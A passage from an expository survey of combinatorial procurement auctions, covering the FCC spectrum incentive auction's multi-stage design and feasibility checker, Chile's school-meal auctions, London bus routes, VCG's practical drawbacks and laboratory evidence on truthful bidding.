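The FCC didn't know in advance how many channels the mobile companies would pay for. It first tried to clear 21 channels, and when the sale of the spectrum didn't cover the cost, it started another stage with a lower target. The fourth stage, with a target of 14 channels, succeeded. The drawback of using several stages is that a station that leaves in an early stage keeps its right to a channel in all later ones.

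Suppose three stations in a row are worth 10, 8 and 3 to their owners. The first and second can't share a channel. The second and third can't share a channel or use adjacent ones. If the buyer reserves two channels for television from the start, the first two stations drop out of the auction at 10 and 8 and stay on the air. The third no longer fits, so its price freezes at 8. If the buyer first tries to reserve only one channel, the first station drops out at 10, and the second no longer fits, so its price freezes at 10. The third drops out at 3, since it can share the channel with the first. When the second channel becomes available, the second station still can't fit next to the third, so the buyer pays 10 for a station worth 8 instead of 8 for one worth 3.

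In simulations of only the UHF band, running four stages instead of one raised both payments and social cost by roughly 5% under the older model and 10% under the bid-based one. In the one-stage comparison with VCG near New York, social cost was 5% above the optimum. If that gap also holds nationally, a four-stage UHF auction would have a social cost about 10% to 16% above the optimum.

The study proposes a remedy called *early stopping*, in which the mobile companies bid first and the reverse auction stops as soon as its cost exceeds what they offer. In the three-station example, if the companies offered less than 10, the first stage would stop when the second station froze, before the third one left. In simulations, early stopping came within about 1% of an auction that started with the right target. In the real auction, the payments owed to frozen stations exceeded $50 billion after the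 first round and reached $86 billion by the end of the first stage, while the mobile companies offered $23 billion. Early stopping would have ended that stage in its first round instead of after a month.

Giving every station the same score raised payments by almost half under the older value model but lowered them by 12% under the bid-based model. Even under the older model, when the auction used only the UHF band, scoring stations by interference alone gave payments 7% lower than the FCC's scores did. The 24% saving against VCG came from the older model and only from the New York region. It may be real there under those values, but the nationwide results give little reason to expect it elsewhere.

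### How much the feasibility checker matters

The FCC's checker, SATFC, runs eight algorithms in parallel. Its designers chose complementary algorithms by automatically searching over 191 parameters, and trained them on problems from the FCC's own simulations. A station that asks to leave the auction adds one member to a set that already fits, so some of the algorithms first try to rearrange only that station's neighbours. SATFC solved 96% of difficult test problems within a minute, against 80% for the best standard solver.

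In the nationwide simulations, replacing SATFC with that solver raised the payments and the social cost by between 22% and 45%, depending on the value model and on whether the auction used the VHF bands. An even simpler checker looks for a free channel for the new station without moving any other. Newman and colleagues found in 2017 that it solved 98.0% of the problems in a nationwide auction, while SATFC solved 99.9%. With the simple checker, the buyer paid 3.55 times as much, an extra $5.1 billion, and the social cost was 2.85 times as high. The small gap in solve rates can matter this much because most of the problems are trivial, and wrongly concluding just once that a station doesn't fit can freeze it permanently at a high price.

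More computing time would have made little difference to the real auction. In one test, the software retried a station in the next round after a time-out instead of freezing it, which improved both measures by about 0.5% to 1%. In another test, the software had an hour per round and processed the easiest checks first. The social cost fell by about 1%, while payments fell by 1% under one model and rose by 0.5% under the other. The remaining loss must therefore come almost entirely from the greedy order in which stations leave and from running several stages.

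### What the simulations leave untested

No one has measured the gap to the optimum on more than 218 stations. A region around New York may be harder than most of the country because its stations are densely linked, but a nationwide auction also has longer chains of conflicts and more time-outs. The small instances had no VHF bands, no Canadian stations and only one stage.

The simulated stations are also assumed to bid honestly. This is reasonable for a single UHF station that can only sell or stay, because honesty is an obviously dominant strategy, but not when the VHF bands are included. A station that asked to move to a VHF channel could find it already taken, and in the real auction only 52% of bids to move to the lower VHF band and 13% of those for the upper one succeeded. Some stations may have done better by asking for a VHF channel before it was their most profitable option. Newman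 and colleagues know of no equilibrium strategy for this version, so their simulated stations choose the best offer in each round.

Owners of several stations are a more serious gap, because a clock auction isn't truthful for them. Suppose four stations all interfere with one another and two channels are left, so the buyer must buy two stations. Two of the stations, worth 20 and 8, have separate owners, and one firm owns the other two, worth 3 and 2. If everyone bids truthfully, the stations worth 20 and 8 leave the auction, and the firm sells both of its stations for 8 each, a profit of 11. If the firm instead keeps its station worth 3 out of the auction, that station takes one channel, and the station worth 20 leaves and takes the other. The prices of the remaining two stations then freeze at 20, and the firm sells one station for a profit of 18. The social cost doubles from 5 to 10, and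 the buyer pays 40 instead of 16.

Under VCG, the firm would have no incentive to misreport its values. Without the firm, the buyer would have to buy the stations worth 20 and 8, so it would pay the firm 28 for both of its stations. The social cost would be 5.

This problem grew after the design was mostly complete, when investors bought several stations in the same markets. Doraszelski and colleagues simulated it, but only for regions with at most 8% of the UHF stations, and they skipped some feasibility checks to save time. They concluded that the FCC could have reduced the harm by restricting which of their stations owners could enter. The comparisons with VCG and the nationwide simulations do not model owners of several stations, so their figures for payments and social cost are too low if many owners held stations back.

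## Field data and laboratory experiments

The simulated television stations all bid their true values. Most buyers who accept bundle bids pay the winners what they asked, so real suppliers usually have a reason to bid above their costs, by a margin that only they know. Researchers can still use field data to test a truthful mechanism indirectly, by estimating the costs from the bids, finding the suppliers who would have been cheapest, and recalculating the payments under a different rule. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the costs and can see whether people report them.

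### School meals in Chile

The best-studied case is the auction in which the Chilean government buys breakfast and lunch for about 2.5 million schoolchildren. *The Design of Combinatorial Auctions for Procurement* (Olivares, Weintraub and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. Each year the government auctions three-year contracts for a third of the country's roughly 100 school districts. Catering firms submit sealed prices for packages of one to eight districts, and the government accepts or rejects each package as a whole. The menus are standard, so firms that meet the quality requirements compete only on price.

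In 2003 the government auctioned contracts for 32 districts, and twenty firms submitted about 2,000 bids each. Choosing the winners was the covering problem described at the start, with extra rules to keep the market competitive. For example, no firm could hold contracts for more than 16% of the country's meals, and every region needed a minimum number of suppliers.

The government solves this problem exactly, as the auction's designers explain in *No Such Thing As A Free Lunch* (2009), an article for INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers. A typical instance has about 90,000 yes-or-no variables. The designers solved it to optimality under many scenarios for menus and demand, and officials look at no more than 200 of these. The whole process, including paperwork, usually takes at most ten days. The designers calculate that an award costing 2% more than the optimum would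 waste $10 million.

### Working back from bids to costs

For a single contract, the reasoning is short. A firm with cost c that bids b expects a profit of (b − c)·G(b), where G(b) is its chance of winning. At the best bid, the gain from asking slightly more exactly offsets the lower chance of winning, which gives

b − c = G(b) / |G′(b)|.

Suppose a bid of 100 wins 40% of the time, and raising it by 1 lowers that chance by 4 percentage points. The markup must then be 40/4 = 10, and the cost 90. The researcher sees the bid and can estimate the chance of winning at each price from the rivals' bids, so they can calculate the cost.

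Package bids complicate this, because a firm that raises the price of one package may win another of its own packages instead. The equations, one per package, therefore have to be solved together. Estelle Cantillon and Martin Pesendorfer did so for auctions of two or three London bus routes, where a firm can bid on at most seven packages. In Chile a firm may submit thousands of bids, most with a chance of winning too small to measure.

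Kim, Olivares and Weintraub, in *Structural Estimation of a Large-Scale Procurement Combinatorial Auction*, proposed letting each firm choose only a few markups. Kim (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of Procurement Combinatorial Auctions*, applied this by having each firm set one markup per meal for packages of a given size, with separate markups for the packages most likely to win. To find the chances of winning, Kim estimated the distribution of rivals' bids, drew many sets of bids from it, and determined the winners each time. Kim could also solve the full set of equations in two small auctions, of eight and six districts, and there the two methods' estimates of the winners' total cost differed by less than 0.1%.

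In 2003 the method recovered costs for only about 13% of the bids, since the others had almost no chance of winning. For two firms with very low bids, it implied negative costs for some packages. Kim had some grounds for leaving these firms out, since the government had already disqualified both over quality. The method also assumes that firms know roughly how their rivals bid and choose their own bids as well as they can in response. If they set prices by rule of thumb, the estimated costs are wrong.

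Kim's estimate that winners' margins averaged 4.8% in 2003 is in line with the government's own figure. A government survey that the auction's designers cite found that suppliers' average profit on sales rose from 3.2% before the new system to 4.9% after it.

Another way to recover the costs, besides Kim's method, is to use the bids that a firm could have submitted but didn't. The firm's expected profit is linear in its costs, so each such set of bids gives a linear inequality that the costs must satisfy. *Identification using Revealed Preferences in Linearly Separable Models* develops this idea for a wide class of problems and applies it to the same Chilean auction.

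### How close the auction came to the optimum

| | 2003 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Districts | 32 | 23 |
| Firms | 20 | 16 |
| Government paid, $ million a year | 70.5 | 53.4 |
| Winners' estimated costs | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| Estimated optimal social cost | 66.2 | 50.7 |
| Extra social cost | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Estimated VCG payments | 70.3 | 53.5 |

The optimum here is the cheapest allocation that obeys the government's rules on market share and the number of suppliers. To find it, Kim needed each firm's costs for packages it hadn't bid on, and extrapolated them from the packages it had. This may make the optimum look too cheap and so overstate the loss, because firms tend to bid where their costs are low. With only the directly recovered costs, the loss in 2003 falls to 0.65%. On the other hand, the loss may be understated, because Kim could search only the 30,000 or so packages that received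 a bid, out of millions possible, and the true optimum may include some of the others.

This loss comes from markups that differ between firms and between packages, not from computation, since the government found the lowest total bid. In 2003, one firm that was very likely to win something marked up its bids over cost by 23% of the average bid price on single districts, but by only 7% on packages of six. Such a firm can make its large packages look relatively cheap and win a district that another firm would serve for less. Kim found that one winner of eight districts had done this. However, at least 75% of the package discount in 2003 reflected savings from serving several districts together.

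The government spreads the work by limiting market share and requiring a minimum number of winners in the auction. Without these rules, the optimal social cost would have been 0.57% lower in 2003 and 2.8% lower in 2005. The government accepts this loss to keep enough firms in the market for later auctions.

### What VCG would have changed

If firms bid honestly under VCG, they bid their costs, so Kim could compute the VCG payments from the cost estimates. These payments were 0.3% lower than what the government actually paid in 2003 and 0.2% higher in 2005. In the 2003 auction, VCG would have cut the social cost by about $1 million a year, but the government would have saved only $0.2 million. The suppliers' total profit would have risen from $3.3 million to $4.1 million.

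The payments are moderate because removing one winner raises the total cost by only 0.6% on average. The estimated optimal allocation in 2003 has ten winners, who would share the $4.1 million. Kim also proves that if every firm bids on every package, and combining packages never raises a firm's costs, the VCG total can't exceed the sum of the second-lowest bids for each district alone. With 14 to 19 firms bidding in each region, the second-lowest bid is unlikely to be far above the lowest.

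By the same figures, small optimization errors could badly distort VCG prices here. A solver that stopped 1% above the optimum in one run would misstate that run's total by $0.66 million, more than the average winner's VCG profit of about $0.41 million. The Chilean government could solve the problem exactly, and VCG would have needed about eleven solver runs.

The case for a faster truthful rule is weak in the Chilean auction, and the known rules fit it badly. A catering firm has a different private cost for each of thousands of packages, and because combining districts saves money, a package's cost is not the sum of its districts' costs. Greedy set cover is truthful only for single-minded suppliers. Even for them, it guarantees only a cost within 2.72 times the optimum when packages contain up to eight districts, whereas the existing pay-as-bid auction came within about 1.5% of the optimum.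 Greedy might do far better than its guarantee on these data, but Kim compared the existing auction only with VCG, so the Chilean study doesn't show what greedy would have cost. A truthful rule whose allocation cost exceeded the optimum by more than about 1.5% would have done worse than the existing auction.

### London bus routes

London's bus network has about 800 routes. Since privatization in 1984, the city has awarded them to private operators through auctions in which operators may bid on packages. According to Olivares and colleagues, each auction that Cantillon and Pesendorfer studied had at most three routes. Winner determination is then trivial because three routes can be split into packages in only five ways. The buyer can find the exact optimum by taking the cheapest bid for each package and comparing the five totals.

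Operators in London submitted few package bids, and the estimated costs gave no sign that running several routes together saves money. Without such savings, package discounts can only be strategic. An operator with low costs on one route may bundle it with another that a rival would run more cheaply, and a discount on the pair can then produce a worse allocation than separate auctions would. The London data are useful evidence on bidding but not on the loss from approximate winner determination, because a buyer with three routes has no reason to approximate.

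Truckload transport would be a better test of computing limits, because retailers and manufacturers buy haulage in auctions with hundreds of lanes (routes between two places), each of which may appear in many bundles. Kim suggests that estimating a few markups per firm could work there too, with changes to suit the different rules.

### Why buyers rarely use VCG

The economists Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom asked why Vickrey's design is "so lovely in theory, so lonely in practice". Kim discusses their answers, the first being that VCG can pay the winners more than the next-best group's bids, as it does with P and Q. Chile avoided this because a caterer can easily price one more package, so the firms submitted thousands. Where bundles are hard to price, Kim expects firms to bid on few of them, leaving the buyer few alternatives to hold the payments down.

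Kim also cites collusion, including among losers. In the small instance, P and Q win if everyone bids honestly. If R, S and T agree to bid 1 each, they win instead. VCG pays R 10, S 6 and T 6, so all three profit, and the buyer pays 22 for work that costs 13. If one of them bid honestly instead, the other two would still profit, but if two did, the third would be paid 1 less than its cost.

A single firm can do something similar by entering under two names. Suppose one firm owns both P and Q. As one bidder, it would be paid 13 for work that costs 12. If it enters as two bidders and each bids 0, VCG pays each of them 9, or 18 in total. Chile's government guards against split firms in its pay-as-bid auction by keeping strict ownership records and treating related companies as one bidder. A buyer who switched to VCG would depend on those records much more.

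VCG also requires winners to disclose their exact costs. Milgrom and Segal note that suppliers may worry about misuse of this information, and that a public buyer may not want everyone to see how far its payments exceed what the winners would have accepted. The suppliers' worry applies to repeated auctions like Chile's, where a firm that bids honestly reveals its costs for thousands of packages to a government that will buy from it again.

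Suppliers must also trust the buyer to apply the rules. P's payment of 7 depends on the bids of R, S and T, which P may never see. If the buyer pretended that S had bid 3.50 instead of 4, P would receive 6.50 and couldn't tell the difference. A descending clock auction doesn't require this trust, and a pay-as-bid winner can check its payment against its own bid. That matters in Chile, where, before the auction, officials awarded contracts on subjective criteria and vendors could easily pressure them.

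### Whether people bid honestly when they should

If suppliers don't see that honesty is their best strategy, a truthful mechanism loses its main advantage. Laboratory experiments test whether people see this by giving each participant a private value for an item and paying the winner the difference between that value and the price.

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran a well-known single-item auction experiment in 1987. According to Milgrom and Segal's summary of the evidence, bidders often fail to bid their true value in a sealed second-price auction but bid truthfully in an ascending auction. The two formats differ only in presentation, since honest bidding leads to the same outcome in both. Milgrom and Segal suggest that bidders may behave differently because honesty is obviously dominant only in the ascending auction. Shengwu Li tested this idea in 2017 with pairs of mechanisms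 that lead to the same outcome if everyone is honest. Participants played the honest strategy significantly more often when it was obviously dominant.

In the sealed auction, the typical mistake is to bid too high, which in procurement corresponds to bidding below cost. The mistake is hard to notice because it often makes no difference to what the supplier earns. A supplier with a cost of 6 who bids 5.50 loses money only if the best rival bid falls between 5.50 and 6. Otherwise, it earns the same as if it had bid 6.

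With one task, such errors may not raise the social cost. If every supplier underbids by the same amount, the cheapest one still wins and the buyer pays less. With bundles, equal underbidding can change who wins, because the total bid of a larger group falls by more. If every supplier in the small instance bids 1.10 below its cost, P and Q together ask for 9.80, while R, S and T ask for 9.70 and win, which raises the social cost from 12 to 13.

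Results are more mixed in experiments with bundles than in those with single items. *Multi-object auctions with package bidding* (Chen and Takeuchi, 2010) compared sealed-bid VCG with an ascending version for selling several items. Most participants bid their true values or less, instead of overbidding as in single-item auctions, and the sealed format gave higher efficiency and revenue. Changing prices in rounds therefore doesn't by itself make a format easy. A single-minded bidder in a clock auction only has to decide when to leave, but a bidder choosing among many packages at changing prices has a much harder problem.

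The experiment closest to combinatorial procurement, in Anders Lunander and Jan-Eric Nilsson's *Taking the Lab to the Field* (2004), was based on Swedish public contracts for painting road markings. For some participants, the cost per contract fell as they won more, and for others it rose. The experiment compared three pay-as-bid formats, in which participants bid on contracts simultaneously, one after another, or in packages. Package bidding was the most efficient, and a field trial followed. The experiment did not include VCG, so it supports allowing package bids but does not show whether truthful payments would have helped.

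Package bids don't always help either. Olivares and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirill Chernomaz and Dan Levin, with two identical units and pay-as-bid rules, in which package bidding could make the outcome less efficient when the savings from winning both units were small. They also cite work by Elena Katok and Alvin Roth on multi-round auctions, where package bids protected participants from winning only part of what they needed but made it harder for small bidders to beat a large one, since each small bidder would rather leave the effort to the others.

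These laboratory auctions are small enough to solve exactly, so they can't measure the loss from approximate winner determination, but their results on honest bidding are relevant to it. Greedy set cover with critical payments has no obviously truthful version, so suppliers may misjudge it as people misjudge the second-price auction. Its guarantee applies to the bids, so it weakens when the bids are wrong. If every bid is within 10% of the true cost, the social cost can be up to 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the guaranteed limit. A descending clock auction is easier for a single-minded supplier to get right, but a catering firm choosing among thousands of packages would face the same difficulties as Chen and Takeuchi's bidders.
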